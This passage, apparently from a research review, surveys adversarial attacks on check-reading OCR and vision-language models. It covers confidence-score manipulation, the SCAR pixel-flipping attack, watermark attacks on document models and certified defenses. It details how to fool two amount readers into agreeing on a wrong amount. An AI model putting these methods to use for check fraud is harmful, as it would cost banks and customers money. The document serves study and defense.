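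The attack makes confidence scores misleading without changing accuracy, so a bank that monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice it. In one white-box test on ImageNet, the attack changed the images by at most 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If a user had kept only the 20 percent of predictions with the highest confidence, almost all of them would have been wrong. The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training which images to reject. The error rate among the images it accepted rose from 0.67 percent to as much as 8.29 percent.

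This version of the attack requires knowing which predictions are right, but a fraudster may not need that information. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants to bankrupt a lender that uses a model to approve loans. The attacker could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower its confidence in every refusal.

Lowering a confidence score is usually easier than raising it. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) selected images that the classifier labeled with about 90 percent confidence and counted the queries needed to move that confidence ten points without changing the predicted class. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it took an average of 8.5 queries to lower the confidence and 36.5 to raise it. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the averages were 20 and 884. Softmax explains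 part of the difference. With two classes, the gap between the raw scores must change by about 0.8 to move the confidence from 0.90 to 0.80, but by 2.4 to move it from 0.90 to 0.99.

Forcing a referral to human review is probably easier than preventing one, at least per image. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) show a photograph of a Samoyed dog that a classifier still labeled correctly after its confidence fell from 40.1 to 2.3 percent. They point out that needlessly low confidence creates extra work for experts. At a bank, this would take up staff time and delay deposits.

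Standard attack detectors did badly against attacks on confidence scores in tests by Obadinma and colleagues. One detector scored 100 at separating ordinary attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images, where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. It scored 70.5 when the attack only lowered confidence and 52.3 when the attack only raised it. Temperature scaling didn't help either. It reduced the ResNet's expected calibration error to 0.034 on clean images, but an attack on both right and wrong predictions raised the error to 0.643.

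Compression scaling, the best defense in most of their tests, limited the error on the same network to 0.218. It raises low confidences into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right. That would be a strange choice for a bank, because it protects against needless referrals by weakening the signal used to catch misreadings.

*CalCErt* (2026), a study of medical images, notes that existing methods almost exclusively guarantee that small changes won't alter the predicted class, and don't cover the confidence score. It takes a first step toward such coverage in medical imaging by calculating upper limits on miscalibration. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends attacks on confidence scores to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where it is hard to move only the confidence because even minimal changes often flip the predicted class.

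The most relevant recent work for banks may be on vision-language models. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), three of whom work at JPMorgan's AI research group, attacked four such models with questions about photographs. They allowed only small changes to the image and required the model's full written answer to stay the same, character for character. They tested seven ways of estimating confidence on three sets of questions. In 83 of the 84 combinations of model, method and question set, the attack made wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones.

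A simulated acceptance threshold let through 10 percent of the wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it let through up to 84.8 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected before. In one case, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4 to 18.2 percent, far below the accuracy of accepting every answer.

Using a separate model to judge each answer helped only when the attacker had no access to the judge. On clean images, the judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one 65.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. That average fell to 57.1% when the attacker had access only to the first model, 48.0% when the attacker could query the judge for its scores, and 28.7% with white-box access.

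These attacks required white-box access to the answering model and didn't transfer from one model to another. Heavy JPEG compression removed between a quarter and two thirds of the attacker's control over the confidence. Binarization would discard most of these faint changes too.

### Is a confident reading safe to accept?

A bank that accepts every reading above its threshold relies on an argument like this one:

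1. The reader's confidence that the check is for $701 is 0.99.
2. In the past, 99 in 100 readings with that confidence were right.
3. This check is a typical member of the same population.
4. If the check reads $701, the bank should pay $701.
5. So it is safe to pay $701.

The bank can read the confidence score from the software's output and measure how often past readings with that score were correct. If the scores don't match the measured accuracy, temperature scaling may fix them. But the bank must also assume that the new check is typical of past ones. An attacker can make that assumption false, because calibration describes accuracy across a group of images and the attacker chooses which images to add to the group.

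Suppose a bank has 10,000 readings with a confidence of 0.99, of which 9,900 are right. Fifty spoofed checks then arrive with the same confidence. The share of correct readings falls from 99.0 to 98.5 percent, which the bank might well overlook, but all fifty of the spoofed readings are wrong. (These numbers are invented too.)

Even when the classifier reads a check perfectly, the bank can be wrong to pay what is written on it, as when a thief has washed the check by removing the original ink and writing in new details.

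The best argument for confidence thresholds is that they work well for their intended purpose. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a network that classified about 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. When it rejected the 20 percent with the lowest confidence, its accuracy on the rest rose to 99.5 percent. Out of every 100 images, the network misclassified about five, and the threshold caught all but 0.4 of those errors on average. Most checks come from honest customers, so the benefit is large relative to the extra review required. A threshold also stops crude attacks, such as those at the weakest setting in the output-code study, where the average confidence was 0.546.

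This defense seems right that accepting confident readings is a good policy on average when attacks are rare. But a particular confident reading may still be unsafe, which matters because attackers can choose large amounts and repeat whatever works.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A bank could try checking whether each image is typical of the training data before trusting the classifier's confidence score. Researchers call an input from outside the range of the training data *out-of-distribution*. According to *phepy* (2025), a model can't make valid predictions on such inputs, and there may be no limit to its error. A detector would reject these inputs or send them to a person.

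Li and colleagues built this check into the classifier. Their *generative classifier* learns what images of each class look like, so it can estimate *p*(**x**), which is lost when an ordinary classifier normalizes its scores. It rejects an image when −log *p*(**x**) exceeds the average for the training images by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. A second test applies the same rule to the joint probability of the image and its predicted class. An altered picture of a cat that is classified as "dog" should be unusually improbable as a picture of a dog. A third test rejects images whose confidences differ too much from those typical of the predicted class.

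On MNIST, their classifiers got more than 98 percent of clean digits right and held up better than ordinary ones against many of the attacks. But in the main tests, the attacker didn't know a detector existed. The approach also scaled poorly at the time. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the purely generative versions got fewer than half of the clean images right.

Attackers can target detectors too. *RODEO* (2025) reports that one earlier detector scored 86.5 percent on clean images and 0.3 percent under attack. RODEO's own detector, trained to withstand attacks, averaged 83.7 percent on clean images and 63.5 percent under attack, which is a real improvement but still leaves it quite vulnerable.

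Detectors also raise false alarms. Li and colleagues set theirs to reject 5 percent of clean training images. At that rate, US banks would have flagged about 460 million of the 9.2 billion checks that cleared in 2024. A bank would have to choose a much lower rate, which would make the detector miss more attacks.

How well rejection works probably depends on what the attacker submits. A nearly black image with a few bright dots looks nothing like a check, so even a simple detector should have a good chance of catching it. A real check with a few changed pixels is much closer to the images the bank processes every day, and specks and broken strokes are common in ordinary scans. A carefully washed check may have ordinary handwriting and an ordinary amount, so nothing in it would trigger a detector of unfamiliar images.

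## Changing a black-and-white image a few pixels at a time

To make a classifier misread a binary image, an attack has to find a few pixels that strongly affect the classifier's output but barely affect how a person reads the image. Balkanski and colleagues designed an attack called SCAR to do this. They tried it on classifiers that read single digits, letters, amounts and words before extending it to whole checks, where two classifiers have to agree.

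### Why small changes in shade disappear

Most attacks on image classifiers shift every pixel slightly. Suppose a classifier computes a raw score for a gray image by multiplying each of its 784 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding the results. The weights have an average size of 0.5. An attacker shifts every pixel by 8/255 of the brightness range, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 784 × 0.5 × 8/255, or about 12.3 points, though a person would hardly see the change.

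The same attack has no effect on a binary image, because a pixel that moves from 0 to 0.03 is rounded back to 0. Larger steps could change pixels' colors, but an attack that changes every pixel's value would then flip hundreds of them and make the image look like static. Each flip changes the score by 0.5 points on average, so lowering it by 12.3 would take about 25 flips. Many flips would also raise the score, because a pixel can only change to the opposite color.

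An attacker who can alter the gray photograph before the software binarizes it has slightly more freedom, but can flip only pixels with values close to the cut-off. In the row of seven pixels from the $401 check, changing each pixel by up to 8 gray levels could flip only the two with values of 127 and 129.

The attacker must then choose which pixels to flip. The goal is to find the image **x′** that minimizes *F*(**x′**)_*y*, the confidence in the true class, while flipping at most *k* pixels (‖**x** − **x′**‖₀ ≤ *k*). Trying every combination is infeasible because there are about 35 quadrillion ways to choose even 7 pixels out of 784.

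### How SCAR chooses pixels

The simplest version of the attack, Vanilla-SCAR, flips one pixel at a time. Write **x′** + **e**ₚ for the current image with pixel *p* flipped. The *gain* from pixel *p* is the amount by which that flip lowers the confidence in the true class:

gain(*p*) = *F*(**x′**)_*y* − *F*(**x′** + **e**ₚ)_*y*

The attack measures the gain of every pixel, flips the pixel with the largest gain and repeats this on the new image. It stops when the classifier predicts another class or the number of flips reaches the limit.

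Flipping seven pixels of an MNIST digit this way takes about 5,500 queries. Because the search chooses one pixel at a time, it can overlook two pixels that only have an effect together, and so may not find the smallest possible change. Balkanski and colleagues also point out that, for some simple classifiers, SCAR would need a number of flips proportional to the size of the image.

Vanilla-SCAR's changes are easy to see, and it uses a lot of queries. SCAR makes its changes harder to see by flipping only pixels on the edges of strokes, which are those with at least one of their eight neighbors in the opposite color. In the earlier row from the 4, 1100011, where 0 is black, the edge pixels are the second, third, fifth and sixth, assuming the rows above and below are the same. Flipping one of them makes the stroke a pixel wider or narrower at that point, which looks like the result of an uneven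 pen or a rough scan. Flipping the fourth pixel would leave a white hole in the stroke, and flipping the first would leave a black speck beside it.

The edge rule also leaves fewer pixels to test, but the attack usually needs a few more flips because the most effective pixel may not be on an edge. The extra flips increase the pixel distance, even though the change is harder to notice.

To save queries, SCAR tests promising pixels first. These are the eight neighbors of the last pixel it flipped and any pixels that had a large gain in the previous round. Balkanski and colleagues counted a gain of at least 0.1 as large. If any of the promising pixels reaches that level, SCAR flips the best of them without testing the rest, so it may miss a better pixel elsewhere. Otherwise it tests all the edge pixels and flips the best one, however small its gain.

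The attack on the printed word "idle" shows why this works. Pixels with large gains tended to be adjacent, and those with small gains in one round tended to have small gains in the next. Most flips raised the confidence in "idle", so an attacker who picked pixels at random would waste most of the queries.

The attack described so far succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. For a targeted attack, SCAR measures how much each pixel flip raises the classifier's confidence in the chosen class, and keeps flipping pixels until the classifier predicts that class.

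### Tests on digits, amounts and words

Balkanski and colleagues compared SCAR with two existing attacks that they adapted to binary images. *SimBA* picks a pixel at random and keeps the flip if the confidence in the true class falls. *Pointwise* adds random black and white specks until the classifier makes a mistake, then restores the pixels one by one, as long as the mistake remains. Pointwise needs only the predicted class, so hiding the classifier's confidences wouldn't stop it.

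Each attack could flip at most one fifth as many pixels as the average character has ink pixels. The first test used 100 handwritten digits, ten of each, which a convolutional network had read correctly. Vanilla-SCAR made the network misread 80 percent of them by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels in each image. SCAR nearly matched that with far fewer queries and less visible changes. Both eventually succeeded on nearly every digit, while Pointwise succeeded on about 85 percent and SimBA on about 40 percent.

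SimBA needed very few queries, but it kept every pixel flip that helped at all and soon reached the limit on how many pixels it could change. On lowercase letters, with a different network, SimBA succeeded about 65 percent of the time and Pointwise about 98 percent. SCAR again succeeded on nearly all the images.

The next test used the reader trained on amounts from the Uruguayan bank. These images are much larger, but a single wrong digit makes the whole amount wrong. SimBA succeeded less than 20 percent of the time because it scattered its random flips over several digits. Pointwise had a high success rate with few queries, but SCAR and Vanilla-SCAR changed fewer pixels.

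Flipping a few pixels can also make the text reader Tesseract misread printed words, despite the regular shapes of the letters. Balkanski and colleagues printed four-letter English words in small black Arial type on white and chose 100 that Tesseract 4.1.1 read correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract then reported a different English dictionary word. Flipping one pixel was enough for about half of the words.

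The paper lists how Tesseract read each of 100 words after SCAR's attack. The reading changed for 76 of them, for example from "hail" to "fail", from "boll" to "boil" and from "show" to "how". In 16 cases the only difference was a missing letter. The reading of the other 24 didn't change, probably because most strings of letters aren't words, so the nearest other word can be several letters away. Amounts don't have this protection, since almost any string of digits is a possible amount. Pointwise had the highest success rate in the test on words.

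A one-pixel change is unlikely to work on half of the words in a typical document. Short words in small type are easier to change, because they have many near neighbors in the dictionary and each letter has few pixels. The attacker also had to accept whatever word came out. A fraudster who needs a 4 to become a 7 has a harder task than one who can use any other digit.

Bayram and Barner (2022) later attacked classifiers of binary images with a similar method, ECoBA, which they describe in *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*. ECoBA also searches over combinations of pixels without access to the model. They tested it on two image datasets and three networks. Their results make it less likely that the weakness is peculiar to the models Balkanski and colleagues trained.

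SCAR's lead over SimBA is weaker evidence of how good SCAR is, because SimBA was not designed to change as few pixels as possible. *EvoBA* (2021) describes an evolutionary search that does aim to change few pixels and that needed fewer queries than SimBA.

### Earlier attacks that used shades of gray

The first attacks on text readers used grayscale images and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made an earlier version of Tesseract read printed words as their opposites. They chose 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend", and printed them in 16 fonts and styles. Tesseract output the chosen antonym for more than 90 percent of the words in most fonts and styles, with a low of 79 percent in regular Courier.

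A modern text reader doesn't classify each letter separately. It moves along the line of text and, at each narrow step, gives a probability to every character and to a "blank". The software then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so the steps *c, a, a, blank, t, t* become "cat". Many sequences of steps can produce the same word, and the probability of a text *t* is the sum over all the sequences that produce it. Song and Shmatikov searched for the image **x′** that minimized

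*c* · *L*(**x′**, *t′*) + ‖**x** − **x′**‖₂²

Here *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability of the attacker's chosen text *t′*, and the second term adds up the squared changes in brightness. The constant *c* sets the balance between making *t′* likely and keeping the changes small. The attacker has to get the whole sequence right, including its length. Changes that turn "in" into "ex" in one word may fail in another, because how each letter is read depends on its neighbors.

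Song and Shmatikov also made Tesseract misread details in an email. It read a dinner on "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", "5 minutes" as "50 minutes", and the sender "Terry" as "Jerry". A check fraudster would want an error like the extra zero. Printing was a serious obstacle, because changes large enough to survive printing and scanning usually made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy. Song and Shmatikov did get one printed word through.

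Even faint gray smudges are easy to notice on a clean white page, so *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) hid its changes inside a watermark, which people are used to ignoring. With full access to Calamari-OCR, an open-source text reader, the attack produced the chosen text every time. It needed 60 percent less change to the image than earlier methods and 78 percent fewer rounds of calculation. According to *FAWA*, removing a letter took the least change because the software treats a blurred letter as a blank. That may also explain why so many of Tesseract's errors under SCAR were missing letters.

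Binarization would remove most of such a watermark. Chen and colleagues started with a gray value of 0.682 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 174 out of 255. The gradient-based version of their attack could change this value by at most 0.2, to between about 123 and 225. With a cut-off of 128, almost every watermark pixel on a white background would turn white.

### Newer document readers

Many newer readers use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham (2023) attacked TrOCR, a transformer that reads single lines of handwriting. They had full access to the model and used shades of gray. When they aimed for any error at all, barely visible changes produced output so wrong that correcting it would take more edits than the original text had characters.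 When they aimed for a specific wrong token (a word or part of a word), they succeeded about 25 percent of the time. In one example, TrOCR read "A robot may not injure a human being" as "A robot may now injure a human being".

In October 2026 Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, brought the watermark idea to vision-language models. Their attack, WASP, repeats the word "confidential" across the page and then adjusts the pixels inside the letters until the model's internal description of the page no longer resembles that of the clean page. It requires full access to the part of the model that processes images, but the attacker doesn't need to know what questions anyone will ask. They tested it on two open models and measured how often a correct answer became wrong or disappeared:

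| Watermark | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Random changes of similar size | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Optimized against the same model | 96.8% | 71.9% |
| Optimized against the other model | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| Optimized, then page reduced to 1,280 pixels | 16.6% | 48.9% |

The first three rows cover 1,285 pages, and the last two cover smaller samples. Volunteers judged about 98 percent of the attacked pages fully readable, nearly the same share as for pages with an ordinary watermark. On Qwen2.5-VL the attack worked even when 95 percent of the watermark was outside the text and other content, so it didn't depend on covering the words.

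The last two rows are more encouraging for a bank. A watermark made for one model had little effect on the other, and shrinking the page removed most of the effect on Qwen2.5-VL. An attacker who planned for several sizes did better against that model, but succeeded only 33 percent of the time at 1,280 pixels. Watermarks transferred much better between related models. Those made for InternVL2.5 caused a smaller model in the same family to answer 50 percent of questions incorrectly.

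Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, which first finds the blocks of text on a page and then reads each one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect transcription, the error rose from 0.06 with an ordinary watermark to 0.84 under the attack. In a follow-up test on 200 pages, the researchers gave the software the block locations from the clean page, and the error fell to 0.07 even though it was reading attacked pixels. The attack had mostly stopped the software from finding the text. Check software also has to find the amount before reading it, so the finding step may need protection too.

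An attacker without access to the model can do much less. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR by submitting images and using only the text it returned. Their method changes all the pixels at once in a few random directions and compares the resulting texts, with at most 181 queries per page. None of the nine pages in the pilot test met their standard for success, which required the output to share almost nothing with the original. On a separate demonstration page, the model got stuck in a loop and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. Attempts to make it produce a chosen phrase failed.

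These are small, early tests, and the standard for success was strict. A single changed digit could cost a bank money while leaving the text almost identical. But Sun and colleagues also wanted to make small, specific changes to the text, and they couldn't. Without the confidence scores that guide SCAR, they learned nothing from pixel changes too small to alter the text.

Systems that read text more accurately aren't necessarily more resistant to attack. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested 18 systems on images with controlled degradations, not attacks, and found that higher accuracy on clean images did not necessarily come with greater robustness. For *VACoT* (2025), researchers collected 1,241 images of text that had caused trouble for models or were well-known trick images. About 200 remained after they removed the ones that both GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B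 could read. Newer models have since replaced both, and because the images were chosen for their difficulty, they can't show how often such errors happen in ordinary documents.

Some transformer-era document readers therefore still have the general weakness that Song and Shmatikov found in 2018, at least when the attacker has the model. SCAR's exact numbers don't apply to these newer readers, because the attacks on them changed shades of gray or color instead of flipping black and white pixels, and the models often return text without confidence scores. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that systems that read a page without a separate text-recognition step are open to fundamentally different attacks, so results from older systems may not apply to them.

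### Two theorems about robust classifiers

Balkanski and colleagues proved that a classifier of binary images need not be fragile, even though many attacks have succeeded. Both of their theorems concern *linear* classifiers, which compute each raw score as a weighted sum of the pixels.

**Theorem 1.** For images with *d* pixels and *m* classes, there is a linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its class after any change of up to

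*d*/4 − √(2*d* ln *m*)/2

pixels. For *d* = 784 and *m* = 10, this comes to about 165 pixels, or a fifth of the image.

The proof gives each class a random pattern of black and white pixels. The raw score for a class is the number of pixels where the image matches the pattern, minus the number where it doesn't. Two random patterns of 784 pixels differ in about 392 pixels. The chance that a particular pair differs in fewer than 332 is at most 1 in 100. Ten patterns form 45 pairs, so the chance that any pair is this close is at most 45 percent. Therefore, there is a set of ten patterns in which every pair differs in at least 332 pixels.

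When the image is one of the classifier's own patterns, the correct class scores 784 and every other class scores at most 784 − 2 × 332 = 120, so the correct class leads by at least 664. Each pixel flip lowers the correct class's score by 2 and raises any other class's score by at most 2, so the lead shrinks by at most 4. The correct class is therefore still ahead after 165 flips.

**Theorem 2.** There is a linear classifier with two classes for which a random image from either class needs, on average, at least √*d*/8 flips to change class. For *d* = 784 this is 3.5 flips.

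This classifier counts white pixels and puts images that are less than half white in one class and images that are more than half white in the other. One particular pixel breaks ties. An image that is 20 pixels away from half needs at least 20 flips to change class, so the proof has to show that most images aren't too close to half. The most common count, 392 white pixels (exactly half), occurs in at most about 3.1 percent of all possible images. The 13 counts that are less than 7 away from half therefore cover at most about 40 percent. More than half of all images need at least 7 flips, so the average number of flips needed is at least 3.5. The true average for this classifier is about 12.

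Both theorems are consistent with the experiments, because they prove that certain classifiers exist, while the experiments tested SCAR on classifiers trained to read. Theorem 1's guarantee also covers only one image per class, and that image looks like static. A handwritten 4 would match all ten random patterns about equally well. By a rough calculation, the leading class would be about 15 points ahead of the next, and about four flips would change the answer. The classifier that can withstand 165 flips on its best images would therefore be about as fragile on real digits as the ones SCAR attacked.

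The classifier with random patterns also couldn't read handwritten digits, because it would sort them into classes that have nothing to do with their meaning. The pixel counter would put nearly all of them in the same class, because they are mostly background. The theorems do rule out an attack that is certain to fool every possible classifier with a small number of pixel flips.

Suppose a classifier correctly reads an image of "boll" and an image of "boil" that differ in 6 pixels. Flipping three of those pixels in the "boll" image produces an image halfway between the two. If the classifier doesn't read the halfway image as "boll", three flips were enough to change its reading of the first word. If it does, three flips are enough to change its reading of the second. So no classifier that reads both words correctly can withstand three flips on both. The same limit applies to a hastily written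 1 and 7. Larger images help because the same two characters then differ in more pixels.

### Making a useful reader harder to fool

A practical defense has to make the classifier harder to fool without making it much less accurate. Binarization already does this for attacks that depend on faint shading, which is why researchers have studied it as a defense. It doesn't help against SCAR, which starts with a binary image and makes changes that binarization preserves.

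Another approach is to train the reader on attacked images with their correct labels, called *adversarial training*. At each step, the engineer looks for the most damaging image within *k* flips of each example and trains the reader to classify it correctly. Finding that image for certain would require searching every combination of flips, so the engineer has to use an attack such as SCAR and hope that it comes close. A reader trained this way may still be weak against an attack that searches differently. Training for too large a *k* could also make it ignore changes that a person would notice. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that defenses tend to work against particular kinds of attack and that none covers them all.

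Impressive test results for a defense can be misleading. One example in the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the confidences of a first. It cut the success rate of one attack from 95 percent to under 0.5 percent. It also reduced the gradients, which white-box attackers use to choose their changes, by a factor of about 10³⁰. But shrinking the gradients doesn't remove the images that cause errors. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later defeated the defense with better attacks, and the Pointwise attack doesn't use gradients.

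A guarantee avoids this problem because it covers every possible attack within a stated limit. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) presents one for changes to a small number of pixels. The method repeatedly hides most of the image at random, runs a classifier on what remains, and takes a vote among the results. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the votes in which at least one of those pixels was visible.

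Suppose each vote uses *e* of the *d* pixels and the attacker changes *r* of them. The share of votes that include at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(*d* − *r*, *e*) / C(*d*, *e*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In the worst case, the attacker turns all of these votes against the correct class. If the correct class had a share *p* of the votes before the attack, it still has a majority as long as *p* − Δ is more than one half. The table shows what this requires for a digit of 784 pixels when each vote uses 45 of them:

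| Changed pixels | Share of votes the attacker can affect | Share the correct class needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | more than 55.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% | more than 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.8% | more than 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | more than 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | No guarantee possible |

Using fewer pixels per vote would extend the guarantee, but each vote would then be less reliable.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi guaranteed that for at least half of the digits, no change of up to 8 pixels can alter the classifier's answer. The equivalent figure for an earlier method based on random noise was 4 pixels. The 8-pixel guarantee is a substantial improvement over an undefended network, on which Vanilla-SCAR needed at most 7 flips for 80 percent of the digits it attacked. When Levine and Feizi tested their classifier with attacks, the median digit withstood changes of up to 31 pixels, compared with 22 for the best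 previous defense. A better attack might succeed with fewer changes, so the number a typical digit can withstand is probably between 8 and 31.

The method lowered accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points. In the earlier example of a five-digit amount, a drop in per-digit accuracy from 99.0 to 96.7 percent would reduce the share of amounts read correctly from about 95 to 85 percent. The bank would have to send many more legitimate checks to human reviewers. The method also takes more computing because it reads each image many times.

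The software can't try every way of hiding pixels, so it estimates the vote from a sample, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes this property of randomized ablation and compares the method on MNIST with Box-NN, a different method. According to *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Levine and Feizi later developed a version without this uncertainty.

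Another refinement guarantees that the correct class stays among the few most likely ones. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves such a guarantee for randomized ablation and shows that it can't be improved much without knowing more about the underlying classifier. This could help a bank that compares lists of likely amounts, but a wrong amount could still come first.

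Whole amounts are harder for these methods than single digits. The number of changes that randomized ablation can cover depends mainly on the fraction of pixels each vote uses. To guarantee an answer against 100 flips, each vote could use no more than about 0.7 percent of the image. An amount from the Uruguayan bank has around 50,000 pixels, so each vote could use only about 350, scattered at random over as many as eight digits, and most of those pixels would probably be blank paper.

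## Two amount readers that must agree

A check system compares the amount in digits with the amount in words, so an attack that fools only the digit reader is not enough to get a false amount accepted, even if it succeeds nearly every time.

### Why agreement is usually good evidence

The two readers look at separate pieces of writing, so a slip of the pen in one field shouldn't affect how the software reads the other. For the system to accept a wrong amount by accident, both readers must make an error, and they must make the same one:

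P(same wrong amount) = P(digits wrong) × P(words wrong) × P(same amount, if both are wrong)

Suppose each reader misreads the amount on 2 percent of checks, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong amount 1 time in 20. (These rates are invented.) The probability that both give the same wrong amount is then 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. On the 9.2 billion checks that cleared in 2024, one reader alone would make 184 million errors. The pair would let through 184,000, before the acceptance threshold removed any.

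The digit reader and the word reader seldom arrive at the same wrong amount, partly because handwritten digits and words get confused in different cases. A hasty 1 looks like a 7, but "one" doesn't look like "seven". "Sixteen" looks like "sixty", but 16 doesn't look much like 60.

The two readers' errors are only approximately independent, even on honest checks. A blurred photograph, a faint pen or a badly chosen cut-off can damage both fields at once. If the words reader were wrong on 20 percent of the checks that the digit reader got wrong, instead of 2 percent, the accident rate would rise tenfold to 1 in 5,000, which a bank might still accept.

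An attacker who picks $701 as the target and alters both fields to match gives the two readers' errors a common cause, so the errors are no longer independent. Once one reader outputs $701, the other is much more likely to output it too. The figure of 1 in 50,000 applies to honest checks and can't be used to estimate how often a deliberate attack would work.

### Finding a wrong amount that suits both readers

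The attacker first has to choose a target amount. Balkanski and colleagues found that submitting the unaltered check usually fails to reveal a wrong amount that both readers list as possible. On a clean check, the readers often assign very high confidence to the true amount, and it may be the only amount on both of the short lists that the software reports.

Their solution has three stages. They first run SCAR, the pixel-by-pixel search, on each field separately, with no particular wrong amount in mind. This lowers the confidence in the true amount, and other amounts become more probable. Next they choose the target. For every wrong amount, they take the lower of its two confidences, and they pick the amount for which this number is highest:

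*y*ₜ = argmax over *i* ≠ *y* of min(*F*_C(**x**)ᵢ, *F*_L(**x**)ᵢ)

Finally, they run the targeted version of SCAR on each field to raise the confidence in that amount, then put the two altered fields back into the check image.

Here is how the choice might look for the $401 check after the first stage, again with invented numbers:

| Wrong amount | Digits | Words | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
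| $461 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $501 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| $701 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The digit reader's most likely wrong amount is $461 and the words reader's is $501, but each reader is very unlikely to produce the other's. The rule picks $701, the second most likely wrong amount for both, because the attack needs the two readers to agree on a wrong amount, which rarely happens by accident.

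The rule picks the most plausible wrong amount without considering profit, so the amount it picks might be smaller than the true one. The paper's examples all increase the amount, from $562 to $862, from $72 to $92 and from $2 to $3, but the last would earn a fraudster only one dollar. An attacker who considered only much larger amounts would have fewer to choose from and would probably succeed less often.

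### The test on commercial check software

Balkanski and colleagues tried this attack on 111 checks, using commercial software they had licensed. Both readers returned the same wrong amount for 19 checks (17.1 percent). The sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 25 percent.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The paper doesn't explain how the group chose the 111 checks or who wrote them, and it gives one combined result rather than a result for each supplier. Checks with unusually clear or poor handwriting could have produced a different rate.

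Even so, a 17 percent success rate is thousands of times the accident rate in the invented example, though far below the nearly 100 percent that SCAR achieved on single digits. The second reader probably explains a good part of that difference, but the commercial readers may also have been better than the group's own models.

The software read the $401 check as $701 with at least 80 percent confidence in both fields. Many of the other successes may have been weaker, because the paper's standard for "high confidence" is only 50 percent. Balkanski and colleagues report that 76.5 percent of the successful attacks met this standard, but that can't be right for 19 successes, since 14 would be 73.7 percent and 15 would be 78.9 percent. The figure fits 13 of 17, so perhaps two successes were left out of the count, but the paper doesn't explain it. If the true number was 13 to 15, then on about 12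 to 14 percent of all the attacked checks, both readers gave the same wrong amount with at least 50 percent confidence. The share above 80 percent, which matters more to a bank, is unknown.

For the high-confidence successes, the paper gives these averages:

| Field | Pixels changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in digits | 11.77 | 1,615 |
| Amount in words | 14.85 | 8,757 |

The check images were 1,000 pixels wide, so a check of ordinary proportions has more than 400,000 pixels. The attack changed about 27 of them. Attacking the words took only slightly more pixel changes than attacking the digits but over five times as many queries, probably because a line of handwriting has many more edge pixels to test.

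These averages leave out failed attacks, which also used queries. If a failed attack took as many as a successful one, about 10,400, an attacker would need around 60,000 queries for each check that worked. Balkanski and colleagues mention that access to such software is limited and the cost per query is significant.

### How much the test proves

The experiment shows that requiring two readers to agree doesn't reliably stop a deliberate attack on commercial check software. Whether a criminal could do the same to a bank is less certain, because the researchers had advantages most criminals would lack. They had the software itself, so they could query it repeatedly, and they saw the confidences for both fields. They don't report depositing any of the altered checks, so the test didn't include the rest of a bank's process, such as the amount the depositor types in or a review by staff. The evidence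 therefore doesn't fully support the paper's description of the attack as "a powerful method to perform financial fraud".

The result is now six years old, and there seems to be no published replication. Balkanski and colleagues didn't name the suppliers, so an outsider can't easily repeat the test or find out whether any of them has since changed its software.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Brunner (2022) used a black-box attack to make pedestrians disappear from the results of commercial image services from Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Google. Their vulnerability makes it less likely that the check software was unusually weak. But those services analyze color photographs and have no equivalent of a second reader that must agree.

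### Hiding the scores and limiting queries

Banks and their suppliers could block SCAR by hiding the system's confidences, which the attack needs. On a check, this would also hide the lists of likely amounts from which the attacker picked a target. If the system returned only "accepted" or "referred", an attacker wouldn't learn that one of the two readers had changed its answer.

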